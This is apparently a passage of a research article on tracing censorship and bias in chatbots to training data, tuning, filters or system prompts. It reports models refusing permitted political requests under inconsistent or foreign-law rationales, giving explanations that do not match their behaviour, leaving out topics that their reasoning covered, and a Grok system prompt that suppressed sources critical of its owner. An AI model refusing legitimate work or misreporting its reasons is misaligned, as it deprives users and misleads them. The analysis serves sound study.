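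Forcing the model to skip its reasoning may have had a weaker effect that the refusal count missed. Rager and colleagues compared the model's scores for starting its answer with "Sorry" and with "Okay". The gap was on average 3.4 times as large when the model skipped its reasoning, which they interpret as a stronger tendency to refuse. That interpretation holds only if "Sorry" already had the higher score, because a larger gap in favor of "Okay" would mean a weaker tendency to refuse.

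The results also depend on which questions researchers ask. *R1dacted* found censorship in only 0.15% of this same model's responses to its 10,030 prompts, while Rager and colleagues found that the model refused many topics sensitive to the Chinese government. This may be partly because Rager's team had the model write its own requests about each topic and counted a topic as refused if at least half of the attempts failed. They also say their method can't distinguish intentional training from an unintended generalisation of the training data.

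### Words in the reasoning but not in the answer

When R1 does write out its reasoning, the answer sometimes leaves out the subject of the question. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for such omissions by asking R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times's archive. They used DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025.

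Twelve requests produced no answer. Four returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned an empty reply. For the rest, the researchers counted how many of the topic's key terms appeared in the reasoning and how many of those also appeared in the answer. In 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning contained at least one key term and the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 comparison topics, such as the Maui wildfires and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. Many of the 72 topics involved criticism of the government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

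The result shows that the model processed the subject and then gave an answer that didn't mention it. It doesn't show that the model knew the facts and withheld them, because the key terms came from the question, and a model could repeat the name of a protest in its reasoning without knowing anything about it. Researchers have to test the model's knowledge directly to learn what it knew.

The study can't fully separate tuning from filtering either, because the requests went through DeepSeek's servers. The four error messages almost certainly came from a filter. An irrelevant answer could come from a model tuned to change the subject, or from software that replaced the original answer after the model finished reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suspect covert filtering in some cases. Running the same prompts on the released weights would be a better test.

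To estimate what R1 would have written without suppression, they also gave its reasoning to V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. R1's actual answers more often lacked words such as "government", "data" and "transparency", and more often contained words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the People's Daily.

V3 is a doubtful standard, though, since DeepSeek tuned it too. The words most often missing from R1's answers also included "comment", "objective" and "dimension". Some of these apparent omissions may come from the difference in tasks, since V3 was assessing a piece of reasoning while R1 was answering a question about society.

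Qiu and colleagues also found that R1 produced reasoning for every topic that got a reply. This conflicts with *R1dacted*, where R1 censored almost all the Chinese prompts, typically without any reasoning. The conflict is unexplained, though the two studies asked different questions and may have used different versions of the model. Researchers who quote a single censorship rate for "R1" need to say how they accessed it and how they phrased the questions.

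### Deflections that another company's model may have written

A tuned model can also deflect a question without slogans or apologies, by moving the conversation to a safer subject in ordinary, friendly prose. Users may not notice that it has avoided their question. Some of this prose may come from a competitor's model.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In some of them, according to Anthropic, the accounts had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries about subjects like dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic says it used account metadata to trace the activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

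Anthropic could see what the accounts asked Claude to do but not what DeepSeek did with the results, so it inferred that the purpose was "likely" to train DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. The inference is plausible because other exchanges had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, as a scoring system does in reinforcement learning, and because collecting text for training is the usual reason to send a model so many repetitive requests. But Anthropic published no examples of the political exchanges, didn't say how many there were and didn't link them to any released model. It also didn't make clear whether Claude wrote safe answers to the questions or harmless replacements for them. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips, so it had an interest in how readers saw the case.

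DeepSeek doesn't seem to have replied to this particular claim. The day after the accusation, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported that none of the three companies had issued a statement countering it. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that later, in September, China's commerce ministry called similar American allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice around the world. The ministry was discussing distillation in general and did not address whether DeepSeek used Claude for political deflections.

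If Anthropic's inference is right, a DeepSeek model could avoid a question about a dissident in wording that came from Claude. A reader might mistake the answer for an American company's caution, because it would have neither the vocabulary of Chinese state media nor the fixed wording of a filter message. The answer would still come from DeepSeek's tuning, because DeepSeek would have chosen the examples and trained the model on them.

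A model can also pick up another company's style in pretraining. According to Sing Tao Headline's *Anthropic指华竞争对手设假帐号 大规模窃取Claude模型数据* (2026), DeepSeek has said that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Readers therefore can't tell from the style alone whether a developer chose the text for tuning or collected it from the web.

### Refusals that cite another country's laws

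A refusal that mentions a country's speech laws gives the impression that someone is enforcing them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found such refusals in tests where no government had any obvious way to intervene. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026.

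The researchers sent English prompts from Australia to Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which ran the models mainly in the United States. They switched off the services' content filters. The prompts concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The team repeated each prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses.

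The models refused 34% of requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the restrictive countries, and 14% of those about the freer ones. But for both groups of countries, they declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time and refused more than 90% of requests for content about violence.

Some refusals cited foreign law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand because it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to the monarchy. DeepSeek's V3.2 warned that a flyer about the Saudi government could break Saudi laws on public discourse and assembly. The prompts placed the protests in those countries, but nothing indicated that the user was subject to their laws.

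Other refusals cited company policies that the models didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of five requests for a flyer against Turkey's president, sometimes citing a rule that covered "any political figure, regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour. Tuning can teach a model to give a reason when it refuses, and the model may produce whichever reason is plausible for the country involved.

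The laws don't fully predict the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. The models may have learned to treat a subject as sensitive whether or not criticism is illegal in the place concerned. By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro wrote every requested flyer against Turkey's president despite the country's restrictive laws.

The same caution can look like support for a government. When asked whether there were good reasons to join a protest, the models were more likely to say no if the protest was in a restrictive country. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk in their explanations, compared with 12% of the 145 about freer countries. A user who saw only the answer "No" could take it as approval of the government, though the model may have learned to warn people away from danger.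 The models' explanations are also unreliable, so they only suggest that caution produced the answer.

The Board tested only finished models, with no base models for comparison, and says it cannot determine the causes. Its results therefore don't establish that the censorship problem "goes beyond training data", which a heading in Fortune's (2026) coverage of the tests claimed. The Board does suggest that weak associations in the training data could explain some of the differences, and that tuning is the likelier source of the more consistent behaviour.

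Differences between the models give that suggestion some support. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests for flyers and limericks, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of those about restrictive countries. Google's two models probably learned from similar web text, so different tuning could reasonably explain the gap. But they also differ in size and capability, and Google hasn't published the training data for either.

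Data and tuning may also have produced the legal refusals together. A web corpus contains many reports of people prosecuted for insulting the Thai king, and far fewer for insulting the British one. If a developer tunes a model with a general rule against helping with anything illegal or dangerous, the model could refuse requests about Thailand even if no tuning example mentions Thailand. Removing either the reports or the rule might change the answer, so both would count as origins.

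The Oversight Board's tests did not show the large gap between R1 and V3 seen in the earlier study. The Board used later versions of both models and did not choose its prompts based on how R1 responded. When asked for flyers and limericks about the restrictive countries, R1 refused 30% of requests and V3.2 refused 35%. On opinion questions about China, V3.2 favoured the government in all 60 of its clear answers, and R1 in 84% of its 56. The earlier gap may therefore be specific to those versions or to direct questions about Chinese politics, and it can't be used as a general measure of how much tuning separates the two models.

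## Filter messages that look like the model's own replies

The Oversight Board could switch off the content filters before testing its models. People who use a chat service through its website usually can't, and a filter's message appears in the same place as the model's reply, often with the same apology. Ablove and colleagues distinguished filter messages from model replies by recording both what each service's server sent and what the user saw.

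### Recording the screen and the traffic

Between 9 and 16 March 2025, the researchers put their 80 questions to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 questions per service. A program typed each one into a new chat, so that earlier messages couldn't affect the reply, and saved the text on the screen. The researchers ran the whole set five times, for 1,200 attempts per service.

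The traffic contains codes that users don't see. DeepSeek's server normally ends a reply with the code "stop", but sends "content_filter" when a filter intervenes. A tuned refusal is an ordinary reply from the model, so it should end with "stop".

The table shows how many questions each service's filters blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total of 240 | Stage with most blocks |
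|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input (89%) |

Three experts on Chinese censorship helped choose questions meant to provoke blocking, so the totals don't show how often ordinary users encounter it. The table also leaves out refusals and slanted answers that came from the model itself, so a low total, such as the 14 questions blocked by Doubao's filters, doesn't mean a service answers candidly.

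The researchers also tested the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025. Four of the five blocked the same questions at the input stage in all three places, so being outside China doesn't rule out a Chinese filter.

### Blocking before, during and after the answer

When an input filter blocked a question, DeepSeek and Kimi sent an error code instead of a reply, while Qwen rejected the request. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no explicit error, so the researchers looked for a pop-up suggesting a change of subject and checked that the service hadn't started answering.

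DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also blocked some questions after a web search, when the server had sent the search results to the browser but none of the answer. At this stage, Baidu-Chat sent a complete refusal in one piece, with no error code, whereas a model's answer normally arrives in small chunks as the model generates it.

Search may lead to more blocking, because the results can bring sensitive material into the answer. Excluding input blocks, DeepSeek answered 22% of the time when it completed a search and 88% when it skipped one. But DeepSeek itself triggered the searches, so it may have searched more often on sensitive questions.

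Output filters often acted late, and the text that DeepSeek and Qwen sent before an output block was on average almost as long as a full answer. An output block can therefore leave evidence of what the model would have written, unlike an input block. When Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen about mass surveillance in China, the server sent links to Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch, followed by a passage about the detention of Muslims in Xinjiang, but the user ended up with only a content security warning. Qwen's training data and tuning had not prevented a critical answer, so the block came from the filter.

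Users can sometimes see a filter replace an answer. A language model only adds text to the end of what it has written, so if an answer vanishes from the screen, other software must have removed it. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app began to display information about the Tiananmen massacre, then deleted it and replied that the subject was "beyond my current scope".

DeepSeek was still replacing text in this way almost two years later. For AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek in Spanish on 17 November 2026 whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. They saved a copy of the screen a few seconds later, when the model had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise reports of closed accounts. When they looked again, the same "beyond my current scope" message had replaced the reasoning and the search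 results. Someone who saw only that message would have had no sign that the model had started to answer. This was a small test on a single night, but one clear case is enough to show that the service could still remove text.

American companies also filter answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that ChatGPT's website runs both the user's prompt and the model's reply through a separate moderation system. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures. Gemini returned far more error messages with Google's default filters on than with the adjustable filters off. But the two tests used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole difference.

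### Blocks that look like something else

Only one of the five Chinese services used a filter message that clearly mentioned a content check. The table compares these filter messages with the refusals that Ablove and colleagues attributed to tuning. Chinese text is translated.

| Service | Filter message | Tuned refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." | "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." |
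| Doubao | "Sorry, I can't answer your question" | "I can't answer this question. You can ask me some other questions" |
| Kimi | "Sorry, I cannot provide this information. Please feel free to ask another question." | "I can't answer this question." |
| Qwen | "Content security warning" | "Sorry, I am unable to assist with this request." |
| Baidu-Chat | "Let's talk about a different topic." | None listed |

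Doubao's filter message is almost identical to Kimi's tuned refusal. Kimi's filter and Doubao's tuned model both invite the user to ask something else. Someone who learned to recognise the filter in one service could easily misidentify it in another.

DeepSeek's input block comes without a warning or pop-up, and it is especially hard to recognise because the word "my" makes the message sound like the model's own statement. Someone without the traffic data can't tell whether the screen resulted from an input block, an output block after the partial answer has vanished, or a tuned refusal in similar words.

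Ordinary users can get both of DeepSeek's refusals without realising they have different origins. In tests for RFA's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025), the app answered an English question about a historical event by describing itself as an assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. It answered another, about whether Xi Jinping was a dictator, by saying this was beyond its current scope. Judging by the wordings that Ablove and colleagues recorded two months later, the first reply came from tuning and the second from a filter.

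Doubao's output block looks even more like the model's own reply. The model writes most of an answer, then stops, and a fixed refusal sentence appears as an ordinary response. A pop-up suggests another topic, but a copied conversation wouldn't include it. The traffic contains no explicit error either, so the researchers had to match the refusal with the pop-up and the service's record of the chat. For some questions blocked at the input stage, Doubao also sent the words "Completed thinking" before the refusal, although it had generated no answer. A user could reasonably conclude that the model had considered the question and declined.

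When Baidu-Chat blocks an output, the server sends the full answer, but the browser displays only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. This looks like a model that stopped early or a page that failed to load rather than a refusal. The researchers ruled out a slow browser because particular questions produced the same result across runs.

A filter can also make an answer look biased by cutting it off. In one of the researchers' examples, Baidu-Chat displayed only one sentence about Mao's Cultural Revolution, crediting it with turning a traditional, agricultural society into a modern, industrial one. The hidden part described how Mao had used it to consolidate power and become China's absolute ruler. A reader might blame pro-government training data or tuning for the one-sided answer, but the filter had removed the criticism.

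Qwen's error message can be mistaken for a technical fault. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", the model correctly named Xi Jinping, but the screen showed an error connecting to the model, followed by the security warning. Qwen and Baidu-Chat also sometimes displayed a warning while leaving the full answer on the screen, so a warning doesn't always mean that the filter removed anything.

The researchers attributed a refusal to tuning when they found no sign of blocking in the data sent to the browser. Checking traffic this way could miss a filter that replaced the answer earlier, inside the company's own systems. For DeepSeek, there is separate evidence of tuning, because R1's released weights also produce a "helpful and harmless" refusal.

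### Whether repetition points to a filter

Fixed wording seems like a sign of a filter, since a model that samples its words should vary them. Noels and colleagues therefore classed a refusal as "canned" if its exact text appeared in enough of a model's responses, and assumed that a moderation rule outside the model had produced it. They found such refusals from two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, and occasionally from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan.

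They may be right about those services, but the rule isn't reliable, because tuned models also repeat themselves. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 GPT-4o refusals that gave no reason and found that 72% were identical. Llama-3.1-8B also had a standard sentence. The study found that newer models varied their refusals more and explained them more. Fixed wording may therefore be better evidence of a filter in a recent model than in an older one, but it isn't proof, as R1's stock refusals show.

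A tester can also ask the same question several times and see whether the refusal comes back. In Ablove and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs, as expected when the filter receives the same text every time. Qwen's input filter, for example, stopped 33 questions five times each, which accounts for all 165 of its input blocks.

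Output blocks were much less consistent. Of 349 output-blocked questions, only 29 (about 8%) had their output blocked in every run. The filter may apply the same rule each time, but the model's answer varies, and only some answers contain the forbidden material. Blocking is more consistent when the answer almost always includes a sensitive name. For example, DeepSeek's output filter blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs in each language.

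The tuned refusals in the study always used exactly the same words, but they too appeared in only some runs. A question that drew one did so in three of five runs on average. When asked why Qin Gang had lost his job as foreign minister, Qwen described a normal rotation of officials in one run and cited reports of an extramarital affair in the other four.

Repeating a question is more useful for telling a filter from a tuned model when the tuned model refuses less consistently. Suppose a question is refused in all five runs. An input filter that covers the question will produce this result almost every time. A tuned model that refuses 60% of the time will produce it only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so the likelihood ratio is about 13 to 1 in favour of the filter.

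But a tuned model can refuse far more consistently than that. A model that refused each attempt at the 98.5% rate from *R1dacted*'s fixed-refusal experiment would refuse all five 93% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be only about 1.1, so the user could infer almost nothing about the origin of the five refusals.

Getting a refusal on one attempt and a full answer to the same question on the next is more useful, because it makes an input filter unlikely unless the company changed the filter in between. Tuning and an output filter both remain possible, so repeating the question can't by itself show which one produced the refusal.

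### English questions blocked, Chinese versions answered

Filters can make a model answer a question in one language and refuse it in another, though different training text is also an obvious explanation. When Ablove and colleagues asked in English, Qwen blocked two of their three questions about disputed sovereignty at the input stage. In both forms of Chinese, it gave full answers more than half the time.

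The model never received the English questions, so its training data can't explain why the user got no answer. The direction of the difference between languages is also unexpected, since Waight and colleagues found that models gave answers more favourable to China in Chinese. The reason isn't clear, but Alibaba may maintain separate rules for each language or use a classifier that works differently in English.

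Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input stage in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Kimi's input filter, however, blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in simplified characters but not in traditional ones.

Tests that compare only the overall pattern of answers can miss such cases. *Controlling information in the age of AI* covered around 30 topics and found almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin from three Chinese chatbots. Ablove and colleagues' totals for each service are also fairly close across languages. Comparing answers to the same question in two languages reveals the differences, but not whether the data, the tuning or the filter caused them.

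### Newer tests that combine filters and tuning

Ablove and colleagues warn that the services change often and may stop sending hidden answers to the browser. Their counts are from March 2025. Newer tests cover more recent models but usually record only the final response, so they can't show which part of the system produced a refusal.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 with 216 political requests about lawful, peaceful activities, such as organising a petition or writing about a policy. They changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the four models refused 86% of requests set in China and 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy.

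These figures include blocks by filters. When Qwen's service returned a "data inspection failed" error, the same code that Ablove and colleagues found in 2025, Liu and colleagues counted it as a refusal. They acknowledge that their experiments can't separate restrictions in the service's software from those in the model's weights. A filter that looks for Chinese place names or a model tuned to avoid Chinese politics could produce part of the gap.

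Some replies are harder to attribute to a filter. When asked about a petition, Kimi offered a practical plan for a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for Chinese cities. The four models avoided the request in similar ways in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A fixed filter message wouldn't adapt to the request, so these replies more likely came from the model, shaped by its tuning, training data or a system prompt.

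Similar refusal rates can also have different causes. *Model Audit*, an online test of newer models that follows Waight and colleagues' method, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. Like Pan and Xu, it identified refusals by common phrases, so the similar rates don't show that the two companies restrict their models in similar ways.

### A system prompt that could pass for trained bias

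A system prompt can leave even less evidence than a filter. The model writes the whole answer itself, so the browser receives no error code or fixed message, and no text disappears. Comparing the traffic with the screen would reveal nothing unusual.

According to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, someone had instructed Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". In February 2025, Grok briefly stopped using such sources in its answers.

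The added line could lead Grok to give a fluent answer about who spreads misinformation that left out both men. It could do this even if xAI had not tuned Grok to protect Musk or trained it on text that favoured him. Users might naturally have suspected either, since Musk owns the company.

Outsiders found the cause because xAI lets users read Grok's system prompts, and several people on X pointed out the instruction. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that it was there and said the company had removed it immediately. He blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and said that Musk was not involved. That is only the company's account, but the instruction would be the cause of the missing sources no matter who added it.

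Grok's other answers also suggest that trained bias isn't the full explanation. When Fortune questioned it for the same article, Grok replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation". The article doesn't give the exact time of this exchange, but it appears to have happened after the instruction was removed. If so, the model could still criticise Musk at that point.

The week before, Grok had told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin said that xAI had "patched" this problem, but Nolan's article doesn't report how. xAI could have changed the system prompt, added a filter or trained the model further, and any of these might have looked the same to users.

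## What script, language and translation artefacts do and do not show

Simplified Chinese characters, a change of language halfway through an answer, and English that sounds translated could each have several origins, even though they seem to point to the text a model learned from. Experiments have sometimes found the opposite of what the cue suggests.

### Simplified and traditional characters

People in mainland China write mostly in simplified characters, and people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly in traditional ones. The script of a single answer is very weak evidence of what shaped its content, because a model normally replies in the script of the question. A difference between its answers to the same question in the two scripts is more useful evidence. Censors have shaped much more of the simplified text online than of the traditional text, so a model that learned from both might be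 more guarded in simplified characters.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, looked for such a gap in seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The two versions of each prompt had the same words and grammar and differed only in their characters, which avoids most translation problems. The researchers prompted each model to "tell me about" 1,147 sensitive subjects, including keywords that Chinese platforms censor and the names of political prisoners, and 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They repeated every prompt ten times.

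One pair of ChatGPT answers concerned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in north-west China. The answer in simplified Chinese mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. The answer in traditional Chinese described concentration camps and accused the Chinese government of genocide.

The researchers compared the scripts in four ways. They counted refusals and used software to score how opinionated the other answers were, whether positive or negative. They also trained a classifier on articles from Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia subject to mainland censorship, and from Chinese Wikipedia, to judge which of the two an answer resembled. The classifier correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of articles from Chinese state media and the New York Times. Finally, they measured how strongly the answers associated each subject with positive and negative adjectives.

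They then repeated the test with English prompts that told the model to answer in one script or the other. The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant difference between scripts, based on the p-values they published.

| Measure | Chinese prompt, sensitive subjects | Chinese prompt, ordinary nouns | English prompt, sensitive subjects | English prompt, ordinary nouns |
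|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Opinionated wording | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Resemblance to censored text | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Links to adjectives | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total of 28 | 17 | 8 | 15 | 13 |

With Chinese prompts, the scripts differed about twice as often on sensitive subjects as on ordinary nouns. This partly supports the censorship explanation, but there were also more than twice as many sensitive subjects, and a larger sample makes a difference of the same size easier to detect. With English prompts, ordinary nouns produced almost as many significant differences as sensitive subjects. The script of the answer therefore still matters when the question is in English, but censorship does not convincingly explain most of the gap. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences and the amount of training text in each script could also contribute.

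Refusals are the weakest of the four measures. The researchers treated a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, but five of the seven models refused more often in traditional characters. Chinese prompts produced 9,835 refusals in traditional characters and 7,850 in simplified ones, and censored text in simplified Chinese does not easily explain that difference. Sexual keywords drew the most refusals in both scripts, so ordinary safety tuning probably accounts for many of them. The count also included errors from Google's API, some of which may have come from a filter.

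The two Claude models went against expectations in another way. The classifier marked a substantial share of their answers in traditional Chinese as resembling censored text, but almost none of their answers in simplified Chinese.

A gap between scripts could therefore come from the corpus, from tuning that works unevenly across scripts, or from a filter, such as the one that stopped Kimi from answering a question about China's leader when simplified characters were used, but not otherwise. It could also arise because a model writes one script better than the other. When told in English to reply in traditional characters, Llama 3.2 failed 975 times, often writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet instead. It failed only 22 times when told to use simplified characters.

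### How a slant crosses from one script to the other

The absence of a gap is no better as evidence, because the two scripts share many characters. In the study's prompt about the Chinese Communist Party, six of the nine characters are the same in both scripts, including both characters of the party's short name, 中共. Hong Kong's name is identical in both, and Xi Jinping's differs in only one of three characters.

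A character written the same way in simplified and traditional Chinese has the same computer code in both, so the model often receives the same token. If the model learned from simplified newspapers that praise tends to follow 中共, that token makes praise more likely in a traditional answer too. The surrounding characters also affect the answer, so answers in the two scripts can still differ. The Llama experiment showed this kind of spillover, as training on simplified state news also changed the model's traditional answers.

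An answer in traditional characters that follows the official line can therefore come from mainland text. If that text has affected answers in both scripts, comparing them will understate its influence, because the comparison measures only the difference in slant between them.

### When OpenAI's o1 reasoned in Chinese

In January 2025, users of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model noticed Chinese in the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed. One of them, quoted in Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm 'Think' in Chinese?*, said that no part of his conversation had been in Chinese and suggested "training data influence" as a possible cause.

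Others proposed more specific causes. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes*, Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, and others pointed to training datasets with many Chinese characters. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind blamed Chinese data-labelling companies, which he said OpenAI and others used. On his account, the model's use of Chinese would come from tuning if the labellers' work included Chinese text that OpenAI trained on.

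But o1 also switched to Persian and other languages, which Chinese labellers don't explain. Matthew Guzdial, a researcher at the University of Alberta quoted by TechSpot, argued that a model doesn't know that languages are different, because "it's all just text to it". Another suggestion was that some languages need fewer tokens for certain problems. If either is right, the model used whatever text helped it reach an answer, and switching to Chinese would not be evidence of any particular Chinese source.

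OpenAI gave Gizmodo no immediate explanation. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said outsiders couldn't confirm any theory about such an opaque system. Researchers have since studied the same behaviour in models they can examine.

### What makes reasoning models mix languages

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared language mixing across stages of training by giving several related Alibaba models the same mathematics problems in Chinese and English. The base model mixed languages on 14.8% of the Chinese problems, and ordinary tuning for conversation reduced this to 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, mixed languages on 77.4%.

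This kind of reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, whether the model reasons in one language or two. If a switch helps the model reach the right answer, training makes such switches more likely. The researchers examined another model at several points in its training and found that language mixing increased over time and that mixed responses were more often correct. Forcing QwQ-32B-Preview to stay in Chinese on the Chinese problems lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. However, staying in Chinese helped on questions in the style of China's college entrance exam, so the model's switching isn't always useful.

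Most of these switches went from Chinese to English. On the English problems, QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages only 0.6% of the time, even though Alibaba built it to work in both languages. A model can therefore have plenty of Chinese training data and still rarely switch to Chinese when the question is in English. However, even a low rate could lead to many posts online. The real rate for o1 isn't public, but if it were 0.6%, a million conversations would include 6,000 with a switch.

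*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) tests more directly whether the language of the training data determines the language of the reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning on Chinese or German data never kept their reasoning in that language, and used others instead. A model trained to imitate Chinese examples kept to Chinese 99.7% of the time. Xiao's theory could therefore be right if OpenAI trained o1 to imitate reasoning that labellers had written in Chinese. Labellers in China who wrote in English would be a much less likely cause.

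*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) also found the behaviour in a model from a company outside China, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and in languages other than Chinese and English. Across the models tested, mixing generally increased with problem difficulty and was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. One model's reasoning about Arabic questions contained lines that software identified as Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Some of the Persian may have been misidentified Arabic, since the two languages share most of their script.

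That model was a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On a set of logic puzzles, its average score for language mixing was 0.23, compared with 0.07 for Meta's own tuned version. The score is an entropy, which is 0 when all the reasoning is in one language and rises as the mix becomes more even. So the same pretrained weights can produce quite different amounts of mixing after different tuning.

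In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, a larger comparison of 15 models and 18 languages, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found that questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese. Questions in most other languages led to reasoning mostly in English, and English questions rarely caused any language switching. Asking a question in Hindi does not make it about China, so Chinese in the reasoning is poor evidence that the question's subject triggered special treatment.

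Given these results, the best general explanation is that reinforcement learning causes the switching and pretraining determines which languages a model can readily switch to. Both would count as origins, since a model with no Chinese in its training data could hardly reason in Chinese. For o1, this explanation and Xiao's both remain possible, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare versions of the model trained with and without the labellers' work.

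Reasoning in one language throughout doesn't rule out any of these influences either. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that the developers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 rewarded language consistency to suppress language switching, as DeepSeek did with R1. Developers who do this can hide the switching without removing any Chinese text from the training data.

A language switch in the final answer is no clearer a sign of what produced it, since it may only mean that the question was difficult. Wang and colleagues found that answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, but *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that this no longer holds on hard tasks. At the highest difficulty, one small reasoning model gave less than 90% of its answers in the requested language for six of the eight languages tested, and another did so for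 seven. The models without reasoning training remained comparatively stable.

### Why a model's wording can sound translated

Translation artefacts, such as foreign word order or phrases that native speakers wouldn't use, also appear when a model wasn't asked to translate. Readers may suspect a foreign developer when they find stiff Chinese, or Chinese training data when they find stiff English.

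The clearest evidence that tuning can cause this comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*. They had several models translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English, and expert translators marked every unnatural passage. On average, 45.0% of the translations into Chinese and 51.1% of those into English were significantly affected, meaning that more than 20% of the translation was unnatural.

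When the researchers asked GPT-4 to polish its own translations, the affected share fell from 43% to 25%. GPT-4 had evidently learned more natural wording but didn't use it when asked only to translate.

The team suspected the supervised training examples, so they had the translators check 500 of them. By the same 20% threshold, 40.4% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German-to-English examples were unnatural. The team then had GPT-4 polish the reference translations and trained small Llama and Qwen models on either the original or the polished versions.

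Polishing the training data made the models' output more natural. Translators ranked translations into Chinese from three versions of the Llama model, with 1 as the best rank. The version trained on polished data averaged 1.4, compared with 2.3 for the version trained on unpolished data and 2.2 for one trained on GPT-4's direct translations, so using GPT-4 to produce the examples doesn't by itself explain the gain. All three versions had the same base model, which suggests that the supervised examples are one source of the stiff wording. But the experiment covered translation tasks, and the researchers say that pretraining and reinforcement learning could also contribute.

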